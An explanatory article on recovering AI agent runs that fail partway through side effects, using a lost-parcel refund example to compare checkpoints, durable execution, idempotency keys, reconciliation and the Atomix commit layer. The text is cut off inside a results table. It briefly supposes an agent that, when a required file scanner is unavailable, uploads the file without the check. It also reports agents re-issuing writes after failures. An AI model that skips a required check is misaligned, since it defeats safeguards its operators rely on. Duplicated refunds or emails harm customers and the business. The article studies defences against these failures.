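# Why side effects make AI agent failures harder to recover from than ordinary web-service errors

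## What a failed web request leaves behind, and what a failed agent run leaves behind

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing its own steps and carrying them out through other software. An agent run is one execution of one task. A tool call is a request the agent makes to a program or outside service, such as "refund this order". The model only produces text, so software called the harness turns that text into real requests, passes the answers back, keeps the history of the run and handles errors.

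Many tool calls only fetch information, but others send an email, move money or edit a record. These changes outside the agent's own memory are called side effects, and they remain if the run stops. The harness can clear the agent's memory and start again, but an email the agent sent will still be in the customer's inbox. So before a failed run can continue, a person or program has to work out what it has already done.

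Companies already give agents this kind of work. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) describes a telephone agent, sold by Amazon's cloud business, that greets a caller by name, looks up the order and processes a refund. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports three additions to Amazon's customer-service agents in December 2026.

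### Why an ordinary web error is easy to recover from

When a web page fails to load, people load it again, and this usually works. AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* explains why. Large systems seldom fail all at once. A fraction of requests fail, or requests fail for a short while, so the same request sent a moment later tends to succeed. If a request only reads data, repeating it doesn't repeat an action such as charging a card. The main drawback is extra load on the servers, which can be serious. In the article's example, five layers of services that each try three times multiply the load on a struggling database by 243.

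HTTP, the protocol of the web, has rules about which requests a program may repeat. Every request carries a method, a word such as GET or POST that indicates what the client wants done. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard known as RFC 9110, defines two properties of methods. A method is *safe* if it is essentially read-only, meaning the client neither asks for nor expects any change on the server. It is *idempotent* if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. The wording, which Varnish Cache's *rfc9110* reproduces, refers to what the client intended, so a server may still log every request separately and send different replies. Deleting a record twice is idempotent even if the second reply is "not found", because the record is gone either way.

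| Method | Typical use | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | fetch a page or a record | yes | yes |
| QUERY | send a detailed query and fetch the result | yes | yes |
| PUT | replace a record with a new version | no | yes |
| DELETE | remove a record | no | yes |
| POST | have the server process something, such as an order | no | no |
| PATCH | change part of a record | no | no |

RFC Editor's *RFC 10008 on The HTTP QUERY Method* (2026) announced QUERY in June 2026 as a new method that resembles POST but that clients can repeat automatically. The entries for POST and PATCH follow Jena's draft standard for idempotency keys, which are identifiers that let a service recognise a repeated request.

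If the connection drops before the reply arrives, a client may automatically repeat an idempotent request. Fielding and colleagues say it should not automatically repeat any other request unless it has some way to know that this particular request is idempotent anyway, or to detect that the server never applied the original. Most of the recovery methods engineers have since built for agents try to provide one of these two checks.

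Web requests that write data have a second protection. A web application often handles a submitted form inside one database transaction, a group of changes that the database applies together or not at all. The changes become final at the commit. If the program crashes before then, the database discards the partial work, or "rolls it back", and the user can submit the form again as though nothing had happened.

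Web software doesn't always follow the standard. Nottingham observed in a 2017 draft that many GET requests have side effects, that some clients retry requests they shouldn't, and that some sites even need browsers to repeat a POST. Yet the web worked "reasonably well", with notable exceptions, probably because most accidental repeats do little harm, though a repeated payment is an exception.

### What a timeout leaves open

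One round trip between two machines takes at least eight steps, according to AWS's *Challenges with distributed systems*. The client puts the request on the network, the network delivers it, and the server validates it and updates its records. Then the server sends a reply, the network delivers it, and the client validates it and updates its records. Each step can fail while both machines keep working.

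If the server refuses the connection, the request certainly never got in. A timeout means only that no reply arrived within the client's time limit, and it has three possible causes. The request may never have executed, it may have executed but the reply was lost (a lost acknowledgement), or the server may still be working on it, so that it takes effect after the client has stopped waiting (a late commit).

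For a request that is not idempotent, the right response depends on which of these happened:

| What happened to the request | Effects if the caller sends it again | Effects if the caller leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| It never executed | one, as intended | none |
| It executed and the reply was lost | two | one, as intended |
| It is still executing | two | one, as intended |

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) make the same point about agents in *RetryBench*, a test of how models decide whether to retry. A retry completes the task if the original attempt failed, but creates a duplicate if the original is still running or has already finished.

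The caller cannot tell from the timeout alone which row applies. Li (2026) formalizes this in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using *s* for what happened to the request and *o* for the response the caller saw. Two states *s* and *s′* are observation-equivalent if the response is equally probable under both, *P(o | s) = P(o | s′)*, and if every query the caller sends before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. The three possible causes of a timeout are observation-equivalent. The caller can therefore either gather more evidence, by querying the service, waiting or asking a person, or choose an action that would be right in all three cases. Until it does one of these, the call has an unknown outcome.

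### A failed delivery in fourteen steps

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to deal with parcels that never arrive. The agent has to refund one customer 120 dollars and send a replacement, which takes 14 steps in all. After step 5, the harness saves a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's own state from which the run can resume. The agent then emails the customer that a replacement is on its way and asks a courier company to collect it. The courier request times out, and the process running the harness crashes before saving anything more.

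| Step | Side effect | What really happened | In the checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the order | none | done | yes |
| 2. Read the refund policy | none | done | yes |
| 3. Open a ticket | a new ticket at the help desk | done | yes |
| 4. Refund 120 dollars | money leaves the shop's account | done | yes |
| 5. Reserve replacement stock | the warehouse holds one item | done | yes |
| 6. Email the customer | a message in the inbox | done | **no** |
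| 7. Book a courier | a booking, perhaps | unknown | no |
| 8–14. Send the tracking number, close the ticket and so on | various | not begun | no |

The two gaps in the record have different causes. The courier request could have failed at almost any of the eight steps of a round trip. The mail service processed the email request and its reply came back, but the client failed at the last step, updating its own records.

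A checkpoint can lag behind events in practice. LangChain, the company behind the agent framework LangGraph, documents several settings for saving state. One setting saves the result of a step while the next step is already running. This is faster, but there is a small risk that a crash leaves the checkpoint unwritten, so a crash at step 7 could lose the record of step 6. Another setting saves only when the run exits, so a process crash partway through leaves no intermediate state to resume from.

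### Restart, resume or abandon

Suppose the shop restarts the run from step 1. Repeating the two reading steps does no harm, but the agent then opens a second ticket for the same parcel and refunds another 120 dollars, for a total of 240. It reserves a second item, sends the customer a second email and books a courier, possibly for the second time. Alternatively, if the payment service has since marked the order as refunded, the order appears settled at step 1, and the agent might close the case without sending the replacement.

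Resuming from the checkpoint is better, because the ticket, the refund and the reserved stock are all in the saved history. But the email isn't, so the resumed run begins by sending it again. The model rewrites the message, and the new version may promise a different delivery date. The agent then books the courier, again without any way of telling whether it already has. LlamaIndex's *Durable workflows*, the guide to another agent framework, states that a step under way when the program captured its state runs again from the top, so its side effects need to be safe to repeat. An ordinary email isn't safe to repeat, though a refund might be if the payment service can recognise repeats.

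The shop could also give up on the run. When a web request fails and the database rolls it back, giving up means the user may have to retype some information. Giving up on the agent run leaves an open ticket that nobody is working on and an item that the warehouse can neither sell nor ship. The customer has a refund and a written promise of a replacement, and a courier may come for a parcel that no one has packed.

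The shop needs to leave steps 3 to 6 alone, find out what happened at step 7, and then go on to step 8. No single rule applied to the whole run does this. Whoever recovers the run, whether a person, the harness or the agent, has to decide which steps took effect in the outside world, which can safely be repeated, and which need a person before the run continues.

The three decisions depend on one another. If the shop can confirm that the courier booking never happened and cannot still go through, it can book again even though booking is not idempotent. If repeating a step is harmless, the shop hardly needs to know whether the first attempt worked. These are the two exceptions in RFC 9110, applied to every step of a long task. A person is needed mostly when neither applies, because nobody can tell what happened and a wrong guess would be harmful.

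*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a practical test of whether a system is ready for these decisions. The tester stops the process after several steps, deletes nothing, and checks whether a replacement can use only the saved records to sort the work into completed steps, pending steps and uncertain external effects. For each call, recovery should return the result already on record, bring the outside service to the same state as before, or stop and report that the state is unknown. It should never silently assume success or failure. The delivery run would fail this test. The email failure is worse than the courier failure because the checkpoint lists the email as work still to do, while a careful replacement might at least treat the courier request as possibly under way.

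### What differs from the web case

The first six steps of the delivery run touch the shop's order system, a help desk, a payment service, a warehouse and a mail provider, each with its own database. No transaction covers them all. The payment service committed the refund at step 4, so a crash at step 7 wouldn't reverse it, even if the help desk could roll back its ticket.

Running the whole job as one transaction would not be practical either. A transaction typically isolates its unfinished changes from other users, which is tolerable for a fraction of a second. An agent run can last minutes or hours, and a shop cannot freeze its stock records for that long. Meanwhile, people act on the half-finished state. The customer reads the email, and a warehouse worker sets the item aside. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests deciding whether a workflow needs special machinery by asking whether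 valuable state would be exposed if the process died midway, whether the workflow waits for external events, and whether it has irreversible external effects. If every answer is no, a timer, a lock and a fresh look at the source records are enough. The delivery run involves money and an email, so the answer is yes to at least the first and last questions.

Later steps also depend on earlier ones. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) reports on replays of 18 multistep tasks from shopping, customer support and travel, in a system designed to preserve such dependencies across a restart. When a step failed partway through, the effects already completed stayed in place, while the failed step and everything that depended on it stopped. How much work survived depended on where the failure occurred and how the steps were connected. In the delivery run, no tracking number can go out until the courier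 booking exists. Earlier steps can also depend on later ones. The email at step 6 announced a replacement that step 7 was supposed to ship, so whether the email was accurate depends on a call whose outcome is unknown.

Some conventional web services have the same problem. A travel site that books a flight, then a hotel, then charges a card also has effects at several companies, and it can crash between any two steps. *Challenges with distributed systems* gives the example of a bank withdrawal. On one machine, the withdrawal either succeeds or fails for lack of funds, but over a network the result can also be unknown, and the program must handle that case correctly. Li notes that distributed-systems engineers treat this ambiguity as fundamental and long ago settled on remedies that belong to the service's interface, such as idempotency keys and ways to query an operation's status. Durable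 execution, another mature technique, records each finished step of a long program. Agent failures therefore differ from ordinary web errors, such as a failed page load or a rolled-back form, but not from failures in payments and bookings, which engineers have dealt with for decades. Agents face the same ambiguity as those services, often without the remedies in place.

Agents add a further problem because they choose their steps afresh after a failure. A conventional booking program restarts with the same code and normally sends the same request again. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) explains that an agent working towards a goal may retry, switch to another tool or put together a new sequence of steps. The paper gives the example of an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent may find another scanner, or it may upload the file without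 an equivalent check. In the delivery run, an agent that gets no answer from one courier company might sensibly try a second. If the first booking did go through, two vans arrive, and neither company could have caught the duplicate because each received only one request. Even when the agent sticks to the same tool, the model may word the repeated call differently.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often agents repeat work they have already done. They examined 13,988 recorded runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of shopping, mail, payment and other applications in which agents act by writing blocks of code. In these runs, 1,897 blocks failed after at least one call that writes data. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the block and issued those writes again. An ordinary error in the agent's own code was enough to cause this, without a crash or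 a lost reply.

Models released before 2025 account for roughly three quarters of the failed blocks, so the figure is a poor guide to how often current models do the same. Some tasks also require a repeated write, so not every one is a mistake. Trofimov and Novikov replayed a sample of 200 cases and checked them against the applications' databases. They estimate that when the failed block had demonstrably changed something, 24.6% of recoveries did harm (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

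## The case for recording every step and making repeats harmless

Engineers who build distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines work together, argue that the remedies long used for payments and orders will also work for agents. *Durable AI Loops* (Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman, 2025) compares every tool call to a hop between machines. Van Dongen's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* lists what an agent needs to survive failures and concludes that payment and order systems need everything on the list too.

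All three authors build Restate, a product for running programs that survive crashes. Temporal, DBOS, Diagrid and Conductor offer similar software. The makers have a stake in the argument, so their documents are a good guide to how the software behaves but not to how well it works.

Under this proposal, the harness records the result of every step so that a restarted run can skip the steps it has finished. Each call that changes something also carries an idempotency key so that the outside service can recognise a repeat. The key is necessary because the record can omit the last action before a crash.

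### Recording steps and replaying the record

An ordinary program keeps its place in memory, and a crash wipes the memory. Durable execution keeps the program's place in a permanent log instead. The products differ in detail, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The program reaches a step, such as a tool call. The engine, which is the software that manages the log, carries out the step and writes the result to the log.
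2. The process crashes. The engine notices, usually because a time limit has passed, and starts the program again in a new process.
3. The program runs from its first line. Whenever it reaches a step that has a result in the log, the engine hands back the stored result and doesn't carry out the step again.
4. At the first step with no stored result, the engine carries it out for real, and the run continues from there.

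Schneider (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution*, gives the example of an order program that checks the stock, takes the payment and arranges shipping. If the program crashes after the stock check, the replay returns the recorded stock figure at once and goes on to the payment.

Replay works only if the program takes the same path every time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that even a clock reading or a random choice in the controlling code can lead to a path that isn't in the log. A language model introduces far more variation, since the same prompt can produce a different tool call each time. The engine therefore treats each model call as a separate step and stores its output. On replay, it uses the stored output instead of calling the model again, which also saves the cost of a second call.

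In the delivery run, the model had written the email before the harness sent it, so the log would contain the text. A restarted run might still send the email twice, but both copies would give the same delivery date.

Developers can add step recording to agents they already use. Ewen and colleagues wrap the model and each tool in a function that records results, though tools running in parallel need extra code because their order can differ on replay. In October 2026, Vercel's *Making every harness durable* introduced software that does the same for several coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. If the process dies while an agent is waiting for tests to finish, a new process reads the completed results from the log and continues.

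Replay can also go wrong when the software changes between the crash and the restart. Van Dongen describes a fraud tool that rates transactions from 0 to 10. While a run waits for a person's approval, the developers replace the tool with one that rates them from 0 to 100. The run resumes with a stored rating of 10, which was the worst possible score, and the agent reads it as nearly harmless. Restate avoids this by finishing each run on the version of the code that started it.

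The log preserves only the choices the model has already made. If the harness reports the courier timeout to the model, the model makes a new choice and may well try a different courier. The harness can reduce this risk by repeating the recorded request itself before reporting any error to the model.

### What a checkpoint leaves out

A checkpoint doesn't record what happened between the last save and a crash, though many agent frameworks that save checkpoints describe the result as durable. Van Dongen gives the example of a tool that calls a service, sends an email and writes to a database. If the process crashes after sending the email, restarting from the checkpoint means starting again from the first action, whereas a log with an entry for each action lets the run resume at the third.

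Part of this difference depends only on how finely the developer divides the work. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes the same problem in Temporal's own durable-execution software. If a developer puts three actions into one step and the last one fails, the engine repeats all three. Temporal recommends making each action a separate step, although this makes the log longer.

A second difference is who restarts the run. By Schneider's account, LangGraph and two other popular frameworks left this to the developer in early 2026. Someone had to notice the crash, find the right run, resume it, and make sure two processes didn't resume it at the same time. A durable-execution engine restarts the run itself. Dapr, the open-source engine Schneider recommends, sets a lasting reminder before each step, and the reminder restarts the run if the process disappears.

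Even a log of finished steps can miss effects, because it contains only the results that reached the harness. If a call's reply never arrived, the log has no result for it. To keep track of such calls, the harness can write one entry before each call, recording the planned action and its identifier, and a second when the reply arrives. A first entry without a second then marks a call whose outcome is unknown. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes this pattern as making a claim before an irreversible action and resolving the claim afterwards.

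The three kinds of record lead to different treatment of the email at step 6:

| Record | What it contains about the email | Status of the email on restart |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint after step 5 | nothing | not yet sent |
| Log of finished steps | the model's text, but no result from the mail service | not yet sent, with the wording fixed |
| Record of effects, with an entry before each call | a started call with no result | unknown |

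Only the last row is correct. The email did in fact go out, but nothing on the shop's side proves it.

### The gap between an effect and its record

*Failure semantics for AI agents*, from the open-source engine Conductor, describes almost the same email failure. A worker (the process that carries out a step) sends an email and crashes before reporting that it has finished. After the time limit passes, a second worker sends the email again.

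Writing the record sooner doesn't remove the problem. The email happens at the mail provider and the record sits in the harness's database, so a crash can always fall between them. Pat Helland, who has designed transaction systems since the late 1970s, set out the choices for messages between services in *Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition* (2012), an article in ACM Queue. They apply equally to tool calls:

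| Order of events | State after a crash in between | Result when the run resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect first, then record | an effect with no record | the effect happens twice |
| Record first, then effect | a record with no effect | the effect never happens |
| Both in one database transaction | both or neither | the effect happens once |

Helland considers the third choice the easiest for the application but notes that it is often unavailable, because the two systems are usually separate. Where it is available, a vendor can promise more than durable execution generally delivers. DBOS's *Durable Execution for Building Crashproof AI Agents* describes a refund agent that resumes with "no duplicate refunds, no lost state". In the example program, a refund is a change to the order's status in the shop's own database, so one transaction can cover both the change and its record. If a payment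 company had to move 120 dollars, the transaction could not cover that step. Diagrid's *What are the limitations of durable execution for AI agent side effects?* explains that durable execution resumes the run but does not guarantee that an external side effect happens exactly once.

Most engines carry out a step's effect before recording it. This gives at-least-once execution: the engine keeps running a step until it has a record of the result, so the step may run more than once. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* explains that the company promises only this because a step can fail after doing part of its work. Temporal's documentation also promises that a step "will be observed as completed exactly once", but this refers to the log. The step itself may run several times, and if it charges a customer, each charge would appear on the customer's bank statement.

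The engine can also start a second attempt too early. Temporal cannot directly detect that a worker has crashed, so it assumes a crash after a time limit. According to Conductor, a call that the engine has given up on may still be in progress, and it can create a duplicate if it commits late.

AWS's durable-execution software lets developers choose the other order. According to AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, it can wait to run a step until an entry marking the step's start is safely in the log. If the process then dies, the software reports the step as interrupted instead of repeating it. The developer must also switch off retries, since a retry would run the step again. AWS recommends this setting for card charges and one-off text messages. If the process dies after writing the entry but before charging the card, the charge never happens, so the guide is wrong to say that the combination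 makes the step run exactly once. The setting risks a missed charge instead of a duplicate, but it raises an error that someone can investigate.

Putting a small program between the agent and the mail provider to record which emails have gone out would still leave a gap, because that program can crash between sending an email and recording it. Brooker (2014), a distributed-systems engineer, observed that such designs always leave room for another layer, or "one more turtle". He knew of no neat solution for all side effects and suspected that none exists, but he wrote that the simplest remedy that works well in practice is idempotence.

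### How an idempotency key works

Helland shows how a name can make an operation idempotent. Withdrawing a billion dollars is not idempotent, but processing "withdrawal XYZ" for a billion dollars *if not already processed* is. The amount and effect are the same, but the name lets the bank tell a repeat of the same request from a new one.

An idempotency key is such a name. The payment company Stripe describes the mechanism in detail, and the version 1 interface in Stripe's *Idempotent requests* works as follows:

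1. The caller, not Stripe, creates the key and sends it along with the request. It can be a long random string or the identifier of something that already exists, such as a shopping cart.
2. Stripe begins to carry out the request and saves the reply under the key, including the status code that indicates success or failure.
3. If a second request arrives with the same key, Stripe returns the saved reply and does nothing else.

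Step 3 prevents a duplicate and gives the caller the reply that went missing the first time. A lost acknowledgement then causes only a short delay.

If a request reuses a key but changes the details, say from 120 dollars to 130, Stripe returns an error because the intended amount is unclear. If the first request was invalid and nothing was carried out, Stripe saves no reply, and the caller can correct the mistake and send the request again.

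If the first request is still running when the second arrives, Stripe returns a conflict error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells the caller to wait and retry with the same key, because a new key could start a second operation. Keys deal with a late commit by letting the service detect that the first request is still in progress, even though the caller has given up on it.

For this to work, the service must choose between two simultaneous requests before either takes effect. Suppose two workers send the same refund at the same moment. If the service looks up the key for both requests before recording it for either, it finds nothing and pays the refund twice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* stresses that the database must let only one request claim the key, in a single indivisible operation, before any money moves.

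A key doesn't stop an old process from sending different requests. A worker presumed dead may resume the run while its replacement is also carrying it out. The usual protection is a number that increases each time a new process takes over, so that a service can refuse requests with an old number. Google's lock service, Chubby, used this method in 2006. It helps only if the receiving service checks the number.

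The same limit applies to keys. Temporal points out that the service being called has to enforce the key, and the engine cannot do it for the service. If the courier company ignores keys, sending one has no effect. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) therefore makes keys part of the tool's design. Each tool's description lists the fields that make up its key, and tools that write data require a key from the caller.

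A company that owns the database can often make repeats harmless without keys. AWS suggests inserting a record only if none with that identifier exists, or reading the current state and writing the new one in a single transaction. The warehouse in the delivery run could reserve stock "for order 5512" this way, so a second reservation for the same order would have no effect.

### Good and bad keys for the 120-dollar refund

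Suppose that in a different delivery run the refund at step 4 goes through but the reply is lost, and the harness tries again half a minute later. The payment service accepts keys. The number of refunds then depends on how the harness makes the key:

| How the harness makes the key | First attempt | Second attempt | Total refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the order and the reason for the refund | 5512-lost-parcel | 5512-lost-parcel | 120 dollars |
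| At random, once, and saved before the first attempt | 9f3c | 9f3c | 120 dollars |
| At random, on each attempt | 9f3c | 41ba | 240 dollars |
| From the time of sending | 10:02:07 | 10:02:37 | 240 dollars |

The last two keys are useless because they identify the attempt, and the shop needs one that identifies the refund. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns*, part of its guidance on building agents, says this is where most teams go wrong. It recommends computing the key from the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the content of the request, so that the same operation always produces the same key.

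A random key is fine if it survives the crash. Developers using AWS's durable-execution software should create the key inside a recorded step, because code outside recorded steps runs again on replay and would produce a new key. Stripe likewise tells callers to store the key if a retry might come from a restarted process.

Developers can easily make this mistake even when they follow the documentation. Conductor's guide advises them to use the task identifier as the key, which it describes as "unique per attempt". If that description is right, each retry has a new key, and the payment service treats it as a new refund. Dapr's *Workflow Protocol* warns that a retried step may arrive with a different task identifier, depending on how the developer has set up the engine.

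Temporal suggests building the key from the run's identifier and the step's identifier. This key stays the same across retries within a run, but if the shop gives up on resuming the run and starts the task again, the new run has a new identifier, and the shop would refund another 120 dollars. A key built from the order and the reason for the refund stays the same in both cases.

The key can also be too broad. If the shop used the customer's account number, the first refund would go through. But if the same customer reported a second lost parcel that afternoon, also worth 120 dollars, the payment service would return the saved reply from the first refund. The shop would believe it had paid again, and the customer would get nothing for the second parcel. Each operation therefore needs its own key, which every attempt at that operation reuses.

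Making repeats harmless is harder for agents than it was for payment software, because an idempotency key computed from the content of a request changes if the model rewords the request. The harness should build the key from fields that the model doesn't write.

Finally, keys expire. Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours in version 1 of its interface and for 30 days in version 2, while Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of 30 minutes for its billing service. These periods suit a program that retries within seconds, but an agent run that waits over a weekend for a manager's approval can outlast the two shorter ones. Retrying with the original key may then trigger a second refund. Once the window has closed, Stripe tells callers to look up what happened rather than retry with either the old key or a new one, and to contact its support staff if they cannot find out.

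### Preventing duplicates without learning what happened

An important objection, implicit in that advice, is that a system can prevent every duplicate and still leave nobody sure whether the refund went through. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested how often this happens by building a small agent runtime (the part of a harness that carries out tool calls) and breaking it on purpose.

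Xu collected 96 responses from two language models, covering 24 invented cases, and replayed them without calling the models again. The tool calls added an alert to a list, created or updated a ticket, or moved a case from one state to the next. Xu then caused ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after the effect, lost replies and repeated deliveries, and ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. A separate log at the receiving end recorded what had happened, so Xu could compare it with the runtime's own record.

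The full version of the runtime wrote a ledger entry before and after each action, and the target accepted idempotency keys. After a crash, the runtime also performed *reconciliation*: it queried the target to check whether the action had taken effect. Xu compared this version with three simpler ones that had none of these features, and with others that lacked only one feature or group of features.

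The remedies prevented duplicates. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated delivery, the full version never repeated the effect, while each of the simpler versions repeated it 117 times. The version without the ledger also produced no duplicates, presumably because the target still checked keys. But without the ledger, the runtime recovered correctly in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full version.

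The most informative version kept the ledger and the keys but lacked reconciliation. In each of 100 trials, the process crashed after the effect happened but before the ledger recorded it. This version never repeated an effect, but it also could not determine in any trial whether the effect had happened. The full version could determine this in every trial.

After seeing these results, Xu ran a further set of trials in which the reply was lost or delayed. The Linux figures were:

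| Version of the runtime | Repeated the effect | Left in doubt | Eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler versions | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Ledger and keys, no reconciliation | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Full version | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

The simpler versions avoided a duplicate in 34 trials, all of which involved moving a case from one state to another. The target made the change only if the case was still in the earlier state, so it rejected the repeat. An operation designed this way can prevent duplicates without a key.

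Defenders of keys can partly answer this. The middle row reflects a design choice in Xu's runtime, which reports an unfinished action as ambiguous and doesn't send it again. If the target works like Stripe, the runtime could resend the request with the same key and receive the saved reply, which would show what happened.

This answer works only while the service keeps the key and has a useful reply to return. When a Stripe server fails partway through a request, the caller gets a general server error, and Stripe warns that the operation may have had side effects. Version 1 of Stripe's API saves that error under the key and returns it on every retry, even if Stripe later repairs the operation. The key prevents a duplicate refund, but the shop still doesn't know whether the original went through. In version 2, a retry prompts Stripe to finish incomplete work where it can and return an updated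 reply.

Xu's exact percentages matter less than the pattern. The trials reuse the same 24 cases many times, and the target was a small database that Xu also wrote, so the near-perfect scores show that the mechanism works as designed under controlled faults. They don't measure failure rates for real payment or courier services. The simpler versions had no means of recovery, so they were certain to score zero in the last column. Comparing the last two rows avoids this weakness because those versions differ only in reconciliation.

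The protection also slowed the system. The full version handled about one-seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one. On Windows, it added about 91 milliseconds to the median delay, which is small compared with the seconds a model often takes to respond, but it added more than a second to the slowest operations. The full version also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu deliberately made saving that evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

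Leaving an action unresolved can be the right outcome. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a demonstration in which a program asked a code-hosting service to merge a change, and the tester killed it before it recorded the result. A simple version requested the merge again and reported success, so nobody learned that anything had gone wrong. A version that recorded the request before sending it requested the merge only once, alerted a person and marked the run as failed.

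In the delivery run, this approach lets the harness safely repeat the courier request if the courier company accepts keys, since it will get back either the original booking or, if none was made, a new one. The email is harder because, if the mail provider accepts no key and keeps no list of sent messages that the harness can search, the shop must choose between possibly sending the customer a second email and possibly sending none.

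## The case for holding effects back until the task can commit

The shop faces that choice because the agent sent the email while the rest of the task could still fail. If the harness had held the email until the courier confirmed, the crash at step 7 could not have led to a duplicate email or a broken promise. Several research systems from 2026 take this approach. The agent keeps working while the harness holds irreversible calls until the task is ready to commit.

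The idea grew out of work in the 1980s on programs that save their state and roll back after a crash. Rolling back works only inside the system. As Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, a printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has dispensed. Before sending anything to the outside world, the system must therefore make sure it can recover the state it is sending from, whatever fails later. Engineers call this the output commit problem, which the survey credits to Strom and Yemini (1985). Under the rule in an IBM patent on the same method, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, a message may leave once permanent storage holds every earlier message that led to it. This delays output until storage catches up.

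Under that rule, the harness would have saved its progress before sending the email, but the email would still have promised a replacement that nobody had arranged to ship. A conventional program usually finishes the job once it recovers its state, but an agent may recover its state and still be unable to finish, for example because no courier will take the parcel. The newer systems therefore also hold an effect until the steps it depends on have succeeded.

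### How Atomix decides what has to wait

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of software between an agent and its tools. The layer groups related tool calls into a transaction and separates running a call from making its effect final.

For each tool, a developer writes a short adapter. The adapter names the records that the tool reads or changes, supplies an idempotency key and puts the tool's effect into one of four classes:

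| Class | Example | When the agent makes the call | If the transaction commits | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | a database write, a refundable booking | the tool runs at once | the effect stands | Atomix reverses the effect |
| Bufferable | a write to a local file | the call waits | the tool runs | Atomix discards the call |
| Irreversible and gated | an email, a physical action | the call waits | the tool runs | Atomix discards the call |
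| Idempotent with known outcome | a payment through a service that accepts keys | the tool runs at once | the effect stands | the effect stands, unless the developer has supplied a way to reverse it |

When a call has to wait, the agent immediately gets a stand-in reply indicating that the call is queued. Reversing an effect requires compensation, which means taking a new action to counteract the old one, such as cancelling a booking. If a reversal fails or leaves a cancellation fee, Atomix reports the effect as unresolved so an operator can deal with it.

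A transaction goes through four stages:

1. *Execution.* The agent makes its calls, and the adapters record what each one read and what it changed or wants to change.
2. *Sealing.* Once no call is still in progress, the harness seals the transaction, which closes the list of records and effects that belong to it. If a late call tries to add to the list, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. *Frontier check.* Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same records can still arrive.
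4. *Settlement.* Atomix commits or aborts, treating each effect according to its class.

The agent controls only the execution stage. The harness decides which calls form a transaction and when to seal it.

The frontier check is for cases where several agents work on the same records. Suppose the customer with the lost parcel has also asked to change the delivery address, and a second agent is handling that request. Atomix numbers the work with a counter that only goes up, and it calls the numbers epochs. It also keeps a frontier for every resource *r*, such as an order or a stock item. The harness may raise *frontier(r)* to a number *e* only after every transaction numbered below *e* that touches *r* has finished. A sealed transaction *T* can then commit only when

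*frontier(r) ≥ e(T)* for every *r* in *R(T)*.

*R(T)* is the set of resources that transaction *T* read or might change, and *e(T)* is the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects. *T* commits once all earlier-numbered work on those resources is over.

Suppose the address change has epoch 7 and the delivery run's transaction has epoch 9. While the address change is open, the frontier for order 5512 cannot go above 7, so the email waits. When the address change finishes, the frontier can rise to 9, but by then the delivery run is working from an old address. So Atomix also keeps a version number for each resource. If the version has changed since the transaction read the resource, Atomix aborts the transaction and runs it again on the new data.

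### The delivery run with the email held back

Developers choose how much goes into one transaction. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the smallest group of effects that must either all happen or not happen at all, which is usually one phase of the agent's work and seldom a whole run. In the delivery run, steps 5 to 7 would make a sensible group, because the email is accurate only if the warehouse has an item and a courier will collect it.

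The refund at step 4 can go ahead. Atomix lists money transfers among the effects to hold, but it lets payments run immediately if the service accepts idempotency keys and can report the outcome. A repeated refund request would then do no harm, and the customer gets the money back without waiting for a van.

Now the courier request times out and the process crashes, as before. The email is still in the queue, so the customer has heard nothing. If the shop learns that the courier is coming, the transaction can commit and the email goes out. If no courier will take the parcel, the harness aborts the transaction, discards the email and returns the item to stock.

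The crash may also wipe out the queue. Mohammadi and colleagues killed their prototype at several points, and in all 100 trials where it stopped before a call had run, the call was lost. None of their crash trials produced a duplicate. The harness has to detect a lost email and queue it again, but a lost email is still easier to put right than a false promise that the customer has already read.

Two difficulties from the original run remain. If the courier company lets customers cancel, the booking counts as reversible and runs at once, so the timeout still leaves its outcome unknown. There is also still a gap between sending the email and recording it, although holding the email moves that gap to the end of the transaction. If a crash happens there, the email is more likely to be the only step in doubt, and its contents are at least true.

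### What the tests of Atomix found

The main test used the retail tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customers' requests for a simulated shop. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The researchers made tool calls fail at random, sometimes before the call took effect and sometimes after, and also injected timeouts, duplicate deliveries and failed reversals. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or unfinished reversals.

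| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% fault rate per call (30 tasks) | 30% fault rate per call (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six other methods | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

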